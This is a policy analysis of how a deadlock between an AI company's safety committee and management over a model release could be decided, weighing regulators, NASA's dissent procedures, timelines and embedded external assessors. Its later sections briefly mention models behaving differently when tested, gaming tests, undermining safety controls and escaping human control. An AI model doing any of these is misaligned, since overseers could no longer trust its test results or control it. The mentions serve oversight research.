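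Many companies must also have a data protection officer, who has some of the independence that a safety committee needs. The company may not instruct the officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. It must ask for the officer's advice on the impact assessment, and the officer may contact the authority directly. But the officer has no veto and can't start a formal consultation alone. An AI company that copied Article 36 should let the committee's objection trigger the referral, whatever management's assessment concluded.

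### Which public bodies could decide in December 2026

No public body in the European Union or the United States has a procedure for deciding a dispute between a safety committee and management over the release of an AI model. Several have some of the necessary powers, staff or access.

| Body | Power over a release | Technical staff | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can have a model restricted or withdrawn in the EU, but does not approve releases | Some, among lawyers and policy staff | Limited before a model reaches the market |
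| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None | Specialists in testing models | Yes, if the developer agrees |
| California's emergency services office and Attorney General | None under SB 53, beyond seeking fines | Few AI specialists | Summaries of risk assessments |
| New York's office for AI developers | None, beyond oversight and reports | A new office in a financial regulator | No general right to test |

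**The EU AI Office**, part of the European Commission, has the strongest formal powers. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the provider to try to agree on safeguards, much as the Swedish authority does by telephone.

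The office's powers work best on models that are already on the market. The AI Act has no approval step for general-purpose models, and it generally does not cover research and testing before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's threshold for computing power, so the office should know that a large model exists. Under the Code of Practice, the provider also files a report on the model's risks by the time the model goes on the market. If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model using technical access, including access to the source code.

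The committee's objection might not reach the office at any of these stages. A committee member could report it through the confidential whistleblower channel that the Commission opened in 2025, but a tip does not oblige the office to rule or the company to delay the release. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as engineers. The office's decisions apply only in the EU, so the company could still launch in the United States.

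**The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation** (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department and tests advanced models for abilities such as hacking. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that gave it access to new models before and after release. Of the four bodies, it is the best equipped to check whether the pathogen filters can withstand an attack. But the agreements are voluntary, and the center has no legal power to stop or permit a release.

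The Commerce Department as a whole has more power, because it also administers export controls. In early June 2026 it used them to issue an order against Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that the order forced the company to cut off foreign access to two of its top models, and according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026), Anthropic had to pull them entirely. Export law concerns who may receive a technology, so it is poorly suited to deciding whether a model needs 30 or 60 more days of safeguards work. Unlike the other American laws, though, it can work very fast.

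**The state offices** mostly receive information. Under California's SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office, which mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, has no power to hold a model back. The Attorney General can seek fines for breaches of the law. The law also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a substantial danger to the Attorney General. A worried committee member could use this route, but neither office has to respond within a set time.

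The 2025 memorandum strengthens the California Attorney General's position against OpenAI. If OpenAI released a model that its safety committee had refused, a court would ask whether the company had kept its commitment, without having to decide whether the model was safe.

New York's RAISE Act places its new office in the Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers. The bill that the legislature first passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it along the lines of California's law, which has no such ban. The ban would have given the state a legal standard for stopping a release, but the state would have had to sue and could not have made a quick ruling. Illinois's annual audits would help little, because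 an auditor is unlikely to be there during a 60-day dispute.

An AI company could still refer a dispute to one of these bodies. Its charter could require that a disputed model stay unreleased until CAISI has tested it against an agreed list of attacks, with an end date in case the center does not reply. The company would then apply its own rule to the test results to reach a decision. The center might still decline, since it would be taking sides in a private company's argument.

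### The White House request of June 2026

The closest the United States has come to a government ruling on a release began with a request that had no clear legal basis. On 25 June 2026, The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Two White House offices made the request, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

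OpenAI agreed to begin with a small group of partners. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, Babu reported for Reuters. The company confirmed the limited launch the next day and hoped to make the model generally available within weeks.

Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary process in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, the order included a promise that it would not become a licensing regime. OpenAI executives said in a briefing that the process did not exist yet. Nobody had therefore defined what question the officials had to answer, how long they had, or how OpenAI could appeal.

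OpenAI complied but objected to making government approval permanent. It argued that keeping strong tools from ordinary users, developers and network defenders would leave critical infrastructure more exposed. This argument is serious when a model's main danger is hacking, since defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix weaknesses. It is much weaker for the pathogen filters in the example, because few people need a model's help making a pathogen to defend against one.

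The request came from outside OpenAI, and nothing in the reports suggests that its safety committee had refused the model, so this was not a deadlock between a committee and management. But it shows that a government can hold back a release within days without a new statute, at least when the company is willing to cooperate. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to expect that refusing would bring something worse.

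### Political pressure, secrecy and blame

Whoever controls a regulator that can stop releases could use that power for other ends. Semafor noted that the administration had first removed Biden-era rules on safety reviews and then changed direction, and that it was in a legal fight with Anthropic over the military's use of its AI. The security concerns may well have been real, since officials reportedly considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as Anthropic's restricted models. But an official who decides on a company's release while fighting that company in court will look partial, and could also press a safety committee to give way when the government wants a model quickly.

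Sweden has some protection against this. Its constitution forbids ministers from telling an agency how to decide an individual case, and both sides can appeal the authority's decision to a court. The two White House offices, by contrast, work directly for the president, and OpenAI would have found it hard to appeal because a request is not a formal decision that a court can overturn.

Secrecy makes these suspicions harder to test. The public learned about the June request from a report on an internal company memo, and the explanation was a general concern about security. A government can't publish the details of a dangerous ability, but it could publish the standard it applied, the date by which it would decide and, later, the outcome. An independent body with access to the evidence could check the rest.

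Secrecy also has to protect employees who report problems. When a Swedish employee reports one privately, the authority must not reveal who it was, so it sometimes handles the tip within a wider planned inspection. Hiding the source would be difficult at an AI developer, where perhaps a dozen people have seen a particular test result. If the committee makes the referral openly, under a rule that management accepted in advance, less of the burden falls on one person.

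The regulator would also share the blame for what it clears. If someone used a cleared model in an attack, the mistake would be obvious, whereas few people would notice what they missed if the regulator held back a safe model for two months. Officials therefore have a reason to keep saying no or to ask for one more test. The company, meanwhile, can point to the clearance when something goes wrong. Approving access customer by customer makes this worse, because the government takes some responsibility for each customer it approves.

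The Swedish procedure limits the problem because the inspector decides only whether to prohibit the work. A decision not to prohibit it does not certify that it is safe, and the employer keeps full legal responsibility for the people doing it. An AI regulator could likewise decide only whether to prohibit the release for now. The regulator would probably still get some of the blame after a disaster, but the company could not use the ruling as proof that it had been careful enough.

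## NASA: safety waivers and the appeal path for dissent

If a company has not named an outsider to settle safety disputes, they usually go up the management chain until the top executive decides. NASA, the US space agency, works this way. It lost two space shuttles and 14 crew members, and after the second loss it gave its safety staff more independence and its engineers a clearer right of appeal. Investigators have examined both accidents and a troubled flight in 2024, so the public knows far more about safety disputes at NASA than about any at an AI company.

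### Waivers on parts that could destroy the shuttle

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

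Part of its evidence concerned waivers, which are formal permissions to proceed when a safety requirement is not met. NASA listed 5,396 shuttle hazards and put 4,222 of them in the most serious category, for component failures that would destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. Of those, 3,233 (77 percent) had waivers. More than 36 percent of the waivers, at least 1,160, had gone ten years without review.

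NASA granted these 3,233 waivers for critical parts that it could not redesign or replace, so the figure is not a count of managers overruling safety officers. Any spacecraft has some parts that it can't do without. The problem was that the shuttle program granted the waivers while also setting the schedule, the budget and the technical requirements. A 1988 review that the board quoted had already found few consistent criteria for approving waivers, and written justifications that seemed biased towards proving the design safe.

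NASA later cut the number of waivers. According to *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, Wayne Hale, the shuttle program's deputy manager, said that removing "clutter and out-of-date paperwork" would keep managers' attention on the real problems. The total of 3,233 therefore probably overstated the risks NASA was running. But the clutter was also a risk, because a manager tracking thousands of waivers can easily miss the few that matter.

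### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

On the evening before the shuttle Challenger was due to launch in 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold forecast for the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would stiffen and let hot gas escape. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred among themselves, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that the officials who made the final decision had not known of the engineers' objections.

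NASA already knew that hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how this came to seem acceptable through the "normalization of deviance", in which people in an organisation gradually come to treat a departure from their own standards as normal because they have accepted it before and nothing terrible has happened. The design did not allow for any erosion, but once engineers had explained the first damage and the shuttle had flown safely again, slightly worse damage looked like a small step from what they had already accepted.

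On Vaughan's account, the managers were mostly following NASA's procedures and did not think they were gambling. This is harder to stop than a chief executive openly overruling a safety committee, because after enough safe flights there may be nobody left who objects.

The Columbia board found the same pattern with foam strikes. Over 22 years, NASA came to regard them as a maintenance problem. Two flights before Columbia's last, foam hit one of the boosters, and managers approved the next launch by repeating earlier assessments. During Columbia's flight, the chair of the mission management team looked up that reasoning and called it "lousy" in an email.

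Engineers wanted pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit, but managers turned them down, so the engineers had to prove that the damage was dangerous without the evidence they needed. They emailed their worries to colleagues, but the emails never reached the managers running the mission. The safety staff in the meetings said little.

The board objected that NASA had put the burden of proof on the wrong side. In a model release, the equivalent dispute is over the standard of review. A safety committee that must show that someone will get dangerous help through the leaky pathogen filters will usually lose, because nobody can show that in advance. If management must instead show that the filters work, the same test results could lead to the opposite decision.

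### The independent authority the board wanted

The shuttle program also paid for its own safety checks. NASA's field centers sold safety services to the programs they were supposed to oversee, so a program's budget affected how much checking it got. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission asked for a safety office with direct authority and independence from the programs. NASA created an office at headquarters, but safety staff at the centers still depended on program money. Government auditors criticised this in 1990, and the Columbia board found the problem unsolved in 2003. One official in Houston held four roles across the center, the program and headquarters, and was expected to assess his own work independently.

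The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical standards, be the only body that could waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Warwick in FlightGlobal.

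The board's models included the US Navy's submarine safety program, in which managers cannot adapt a safety requirement without approval from the organisation that owns it. Another was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks rockets for the Air Force. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches with such checks and 14.6 percent for commercial launches. Independent checking probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two groups may also have differed in their rockets, budgets and customers.

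### What NASA built instead

NASA first planned to have agency-wide warrant holders, independent of the programs' authority and funding. It then moved to a model closer to the one its Goddard Space Flight Center already used, as Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) explain in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a talk given there. Senior engineers, safety officers and medical officers now act as technical authorities alongside the project managers. Their authority comes from NASA's Administrator through a chain separate from the project managers'.

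| | What the board recommended in 2003 | NASA's current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Waivers | One independent authority grants them all | The organisation that set a requirement decides, so technical authorities rule on their own requirements |
| Money | Directly from headquarters | May come from the divisions that run missions, if they cannot use it to influence the technical authorities |
| Ties to the project | No responsibility for cost or schedule | The project manager must agree to the appointment of the project's engineering authority |

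NASA therefore took the power to waive technical requirements away from project managers, which was the core of the recommendation, but it separated funding less completely. A 2018 review, summarised in NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive*, examined whether the system met the board's intent. NASA's leaders kept the existing funding model but ordered a search for gaps in it. The manager's say over appointments is also a weakness, because an engineer who hopes to work on the next project has a reason not to annoy the current manager.

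The program or project manager also remains responsible for safety, according to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*. The board would have given a single body final authority over waivers. Under NASA's system, a manager who disagrees with a technical authority can appeal to higher levels of management.

### How a formal dissent climbs

NASA's rules for space flight projects give a team member three choices when a manager makes a decision: agree, disagree but support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. Anyone, however junior, can raise a dissent, and the rules forbid retaliation.

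Suppose an AI company copied these rules, and a safety engineer objected to releasing the model with leaky filters. The engineer would tell a technical authority, who would try to settle the matter within the project. If that failed, the engineer and the product manager would write a joint statement of the facts they agreed on, their two positions and their recommendations. The statement would go to the next level of management, and the level above that would also be told. In an emergency, they could present it orally and write it up afterwards. A manager would record a decision, and the engineer could keep appealing, up to the chief executive.

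The joint statement is the part most worth copying. It makes both sides separate what they know from what they fear, and it prevents a middle manager from keeping the objection from senior leaders, as happened before the Challenger launch.

The rules set no deadline for any of these steps. If an appeal spent a week at each of four levels of management, it would take 28 days, nearly half of the disputed delay. Partly to stop dissents from lingering, NASA (2020) added a faster route that lets the head of a field center send an urgent case straight to senior officials at headquarters. This route has no deadline either. NASA rejected a proposal to let the centers make final decisions because it would have removed the right to appeal to the Administrator.

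The default favours management while an appeal is pending. A project manager who thinks it best for the project may "proceed at risk" while the dissent moves up the appeal path, provided that the next level up knows. This can be sensible during design work, when a mistake usually means redoing the work. It is a bad rule for a model release, because the product manager could put the model on sale and the public would bear the risk until someone decided the appeal.

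NASA also expects dissenters to bring data. In 2020 it replaced the term "dissenting opinion" with "formal dissent" because "opinion" suggested that an objection did not need data. The requirement keeps out vague complaints, but it would have worked against the Columbia engineers, who lacked data because managers had refused to get it. An AI company with such a rule should also let dissenters order the tests they need, such as another round of attacks on the model's safety filters.

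### Starliner: a cautious decision after a bad summer

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on a test flight planned for eight to 14 days. Five of its thrusters failed on the approach, and for a while it could not move forward. Four recovered, and the capsule docked. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer assessing whether the pair could safely return in it.

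On 24 August NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) reports that officials described the decision as unanimous. After weeks of tests, engineers still could not predict how the thrusters would behave on the way down, and this time NASA treated that uncertainty as a reason not to put people on board. Starliner landed safely in September, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

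The decision was easier because NASA had another capsule, though two astronauts had to stay in space much longer than planned and two others lost their seats on the next flight. An AI company has a similar fallback, since it can keep selling its previous model while it fixes the new one, but that won't help much if a competitor's new model is better.

The dispute seemed from the outside to have gone well. Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief, told reporters in August that he was focused on "combating organizational silence", even if this slowed the agency down. Steve Stich, who ran the commercial crew program, said after the decision that the talks had been tense but not "a yelling screaming kind of meeting".

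In February 2026 NASA released an investigation that gave a different account and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators interviewed 66 people about how the organisation worked, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). Several described yelling and unprofessional behaviour in meetings. One said arguing against the prevailing view was like "pushing a rock uphill". Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe when Boeing should have had to show it was safe, the same reversal that the Columbia board had criticised. A unanimous decision after a summer like that is weak evidence that people spoke freely.

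The path for formal dissent played little part. A formal dissent has to challenge a decision, and NASA took 11 weeks after launch to make this one. Officials said in August that there was nothing yet to dissent from. The strongest pressure on the engineers came during those weeks. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports that Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said the authority to decide had been unclear for an "excessive" time. An appeal path is of little use if nobody knows whose decision they would be appealing. Precourt blamed the lack of clarity on NASA's failure to declare a mishap in flight. A declaration would have given its safety office more responsibility for the investigation.

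Launching with a crew at all was probably the worse decision. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights, and NASA accepted the risk that they would fail again without first solving the overheating problem that caused the failures. Administrator Jared Isaacman said the earlier investigations had often stopped short of the cause or accepted the trouble as an unexplained anomaly, which is very close to what Vaughan described. He also blamed more than 30 launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", Michigan Public (2026) reported. The technical authorities had been in place for more than a decade by then but did not prevent the launch.

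The safe landing doesn't show whether it would have been safe to have the astronauts on board. If the chance of disaster was one in 20, an empty capsule would still land safely 19 times out of 20. During the descent another thruster failed, this time in the crew module, and the investigators concluded that losing the one remaining backup would have killed a crew.

### How far the evidence goes

There is a good case against letting a project pay for its own safety checks. Separate reviews over nearly two decades found that NASA's safety staff depended on funding from the projects they checked. The Columbia board saw the effect in a safety staff that lacked the resources to do its own analysis and said little in meetings. An AI company's safety committee would have the same problem if the product team paid for the committee's testers.

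There is much less evidence that independent funding fixes the problem. NASA adopted only a partial version, and Starliner's problems had other causes too, including the agency's wish to have two companies able to fly its crews. The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing anyone, but it would probably have done so even if nothing had changed. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights by then, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was 68 percent.

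The evidence for written dissent is also mixed. A written objection that must reach two levels of management would have helped with Columbia, where the emails had no effect. But the procedure only helps if people use it. Hyde and colleagues describe "churn", in which a technical disagreement drags on without resolution. Most often, a program has accepted a risk and engineers still strongly disagree, but nobody files a formal dissent. Since 2020 each NASA center has had to keep a list of its dissents and their status. Together, these lists would show how often dissenters win, but there seems to be no public tally.

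Accidents are also a biased sample. Investigators study the objections that managers wrongly dismissed before a disaster, but few people revisit those dismissed before a flight that went well. Three famous cases can show how a warning goes unheeded, but not how often engineers' warnings are right or how many good launches a stronger veto would have delayed.

The appeal path also ends with the Administrator. In July 2025, according to Flying, more than 280 current and former employees sent NASA's interim head what they called a formal dissent from "rapid and wasteful changes" that the White House had ordered. The interim head worked for the president whose policies they opposed.

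NASA's appeal procedure suits a dispute between an engineer and a project manager because the Administrator can hear both sides. In a deadlock between a safety committee and management, the final appeal goes to a party to the dispute when the chief executive wants the release. OpenAI's staff advisory group has the same problem, since the chief executive can overrule it. To make NASA's procedure work for such a deadlock, a company would have to add the board of directors as a higher level of appeal, send it the joint statement before the release, and forbid management to proceed at risk in the meantime.

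## One disputed release taken through each route: time and expertise

To compare the procedures, suppose the company with the leaky pathogen filters had written one of them into its rules before its dispute began. Whichever procedure it chose, day 0 is 1 March, when the committee demands 60 more days of safeguards work and the last talks with management fail. The work continues during the dispute and ends on day 60, 30 April, when the committee will accept the release. The model runs on the company's own servers and stays unreleased until someone decides. Weekends count as ordinary days, neither side gives way, and if management wins, it releases the model the same day.

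### Five timelines

If management petitioned the directors on day 0 and the directors had 45 days to decide, like the US council that reviews consumer finance rules, they would have to vote by day 45. The directors could act much faster than the council's ten regulators. If they needed two days' notice and five days to read the file, they could vote on day 7.

British adjudication would start with management's notice on day 0. The company appoints the adjudicator and sends them the file by day 7. The committee answers between day 14 and day 21, and the decision comes by day 35, or by day 49 if management grants the full extension. Many cases overrun these limits, and a dispute that took 43 to 75 days from referral would end between day 50 and day 82.

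The conciliation board has the most steps. This timeline assumes that some outside body appoints the chair as quickly as a German labour court is supposed to:

- Day 0: management proposes a chair and two assessors per side.
- Day 2: the committee rejects the chair, and management applies to the appointing body.
- Day 16: the appointing body names a chair, within its two-week target.
- Day 37: the board meets, on the assumption that the chair's first free date is three weeks away.
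- Day 44: the board meets again and votes.

If one side appealed against the choice of chair, the final order could take two months, and the vote would come on about day 90.

How long a regulator would take depends on which law the company copies. Under the Swedish rule for dangerous work, management would call the authority on day 0 and have an answer by day 1, assuming an inspector could judge the filters that quickly. Under the European data protection rule, the authority would have until day 56, or until day 98 for a complex case.

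No law sets how long executive escalation takes. If each of four levels of management takes a week, the chief executive decides on day 28. A direct appeal could take an hour, but the chief executive in this case already wants to release the model.

| Route | Days to decide | Who decides | Standard of review | If nobody decides | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds board vote | 45, or 7 on the board's own timetable | Directors | Whether the delay itself would cause a specified serious harm | The refusal stands | The US council must publish its reasons, but a company could keep them private |
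| Adjudication | 35, or 49 with an extension | One outside expert | Who is right, subject to a fresh decision later | The hold runs to its end date | Private unless someone goes to court |
| Conciliation board | 44, or about 90 after an appeal | Both sides' assessors and a neutral chair | What is fair to the interests on both sides | Management must wait | Private unless someone goes to court |
| Regulator, Swedish rule | 1 | A government inspector | Whether the danger is immediate and serious | The stop continues | An official decision, open to appeal |
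| Regulator, data protection rule | 56, or 98 for a complex case | The data protection authority | Whether the plan would break the law | The company may start at its own risk | Written advice to the company |
| Executive escalation | 28, with no upper limit | The chief executive | None fixed | NASA's rule lets management proceed at risk | Internal |

### Which routes finish in time

If the company holds the model until a ruling, and the route takes longer than the disputed 60-day delay, the committee gets the whole delay whatever the ruling. This would happen with a data protection referral that used its full extension, a conciliation board after an appeal, and some British adjudications. The ruling would then matter only as a precedent for the next dispute.

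Routes that finish slightly earlier aren't much better. If management wins, it gains 4 days through the ordinary data protection referral, 15 through a board vote on day 45, 16 through a conciliation board and 25 through adjudication. But management may lose, so a chief executive who thinks the odds before the adjudicator are even can expect to gain 12 or 13 days on average, after five weeks of argument with colleagues.

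Slow routes also rule out compromise delays shorter than the time they take to reach a decision. If an adjudicator concludes on day 35 that 30 days of extra work is enough, they can only order an immediate release, and the committee gets five days more than the adjudicator thinks right. In this example, only a board on its own timetable, a Swedish-style inspector or a prompt chief executive could order a 30-day delay in time.

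As a rough guide, a procedure should take no more than half as long as the delay in dispute. Adjudication in 35 days suits disputes about delays of 70 days or more, such as whether the company should retrain a model or ever publish its weights. A decision on a 60-day delay should come within 30 days, and one on a three-week delay within about 10.

If the company released the model during the dispute, as NASA's rule would allow, it would be public without the extra safeguards for 28 days under executive escalation and 44 days with a conciliation board.

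### Models released every few weeks

Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). That is an average of one every 12 days. At this pace, a company would finish about three more models while an adjudicator considered the first, and about five during the 60-day delay.

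If the committee contested only one release in four and the disputes were evenly spaced, a new one would begin every 49 days. A 35-day procedure would then leave a dispute pending about 70 percent of the time, and a 14-day procedure about 30 percent.

The short intervals between releases strengthen both sides' arguments. Management can fairly say that a 60-day delay now sets the company back further, because several rival models may appear in that time. The committee can answer that holding back one model matters less when another will be ready in two weeks. But that answer fails if the next model uses the same leaky filters, since the committee would have to hold that one back too.

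The company should therefore ask for a ruling on the filters instead of on a particular model. Once the decider has said which attacks the filters must withstand, the ruling could cover every model that uses them. It should expire when a model is significantly more capable than the one the decider considered, because the same leak could then give an attacker more useful help. Some releases in a fast series are smaller or restricted versions, which may not need a separate decision.

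### Understanding, access and independence

A fast decision is useful only if the decider can judge the filters. To do that, the decider must understand the model and its tests, see the confidential results, and be independent of both management and the committee. The company's testers understand the model and can see the results, but they work for management. A labour judge is independent but would need someone to explain the tests.

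Expertise does not make up for a lack of access, as Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. The public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. An expert with only the public version would not have known how close the estimate was to two.

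The decider may also need access to more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. These points matter most when the dispute is about a model's own behaviour. If the dispute is about a pathogen filter, an expert can learn a lot by attacking the finished product, though the company's records would show which weaknesses its testers had already found and tried to fix.

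### The assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Since the autumn of 2026, both companies have let outside researchers work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise and independence, which in its view includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR has six people at Anthropic, and the company can't veto their conclusions.

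These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal document, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

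Broader access meant more secrets to protect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

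METR's work also took 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It involved about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. A British adjudicator spends about one week on a case. This comparison overstates the problem, because METR was answering a much broader question than whether a filter leaks. But an assessor who started on day 0 and worked at METR's pace would report after the disputed delay had ended.

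OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safety controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, starting in early December. METR will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

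NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics think the programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

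In the example, suppose one of the company's engineers wanted to tell an assessor that management had rushed the filter tests. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The engineer's account could still help Apollo decide which tests to examine.

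Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has the clearest procedure for disputes. Disagreements over access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at the company, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. If that doesn't resolve them, Transluce can go to the committee directly. This works for ordinary access disputes, but in a deadlock over a release the committee would be a party, so management could reasonably object to the committee deciding what the assessor may see.

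The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. This gives part-time directors technical evidence that management did not write, which critics have said they lack. But it would make Transluce look like the committee's expert if the company later asked Transluce to act as a neutral party.

The public would learn less. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a model deadlocked over its first release is still unreleased. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a leaky filter, since publishing the details would help attackers. An assessor could still give a good private ruling, but outsiders would have to take much of it on trust.

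### Who has all three in 2026

METR at Anthropic comes closest. It has the skills and broad access, and it took no payment for its assessment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not need the companies' money. But it does need their permission for access, and a company that disliked a ruling could decline to renew it. METR also works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives it useful comparisons but might worry a company whose rival would benefit from a delay.

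| Possible decider | Understands the tests | Sees confidential results | Independent of both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own testers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside directors | Seldom in detail | Mostly what management shows them | Partly, unless they sit on the committee |
| A judge or lawyer | No | When the parties supply them | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Broadly | Mostly, though Anthropic controls access |
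| Apollo Research, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | Yes | Within an agreed scope | Mostly, though OpenAI controls access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Yes, on the inner workings of models | Within an agreed scope | Less clearly |
| The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yes | If the developer agrees | Yes, but it is part of the government |

Goodfire's independence is less clear because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work and cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which counts in its favour.

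The yes in the second column also depends on the subject. OpenAI's four assessors are mostly studying how models behave during training and internal use. An expert in detecting deception may not know whether the answers a filter lets through would help someone grow a pathogen. For the example dispute, a company would need biosecurity specialists such as SecureBio, which Anthropic also uses as an evaluator. No organisation is publicly known to have deep access, biosecurity expertise and a mandate to settle a company's internal dispute about a release.

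### A judge, an expert panel or a briefed board

A judge advised by experts would be good at running a fair hearing and applying a burden of proof. If the rule requires management to show that the filters work, and the evidence is unclear, the judge can rule for the committee without being an expert in biology. Judges are also good at resolving disputes about what the company promised, such as whether the new filters are as strong as an earlier set. They are weakest when the two sides' experts disagree about what a result means.

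Such disagreements happen even among capable people with the same data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's reading could mean a hold if the release rule depended on the threshold, but both readings would mean a release if it depended on overall risk. A judge could see how the outcome depends on the rule as well as a scientist could, perhaps better, but couldn't say which side had read the data correctly.

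An expert panel could form its own view if the science allows it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish test scores, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to pass those tests. On this subject, three experts might give a careful opinion that another three would reject. A leaky pathogen filter is easier to assess, because the panel can attack it for a week and count what gets through. The panel would still have to judge how dangerous the leaked answers are.

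Having management brief the board is the fastest of the three routes and needs no new legal arrangement. In 2024 OpenAI said company leadership would brief the Safety and Security Committee on the safety tests for major releases. This is reasonable when everyone agrees, but in a deadlock one party to the dispute would prepare the evidence for the people deciding it. Schuett and colleagues argue that directors therefore need an independent ally in the company.

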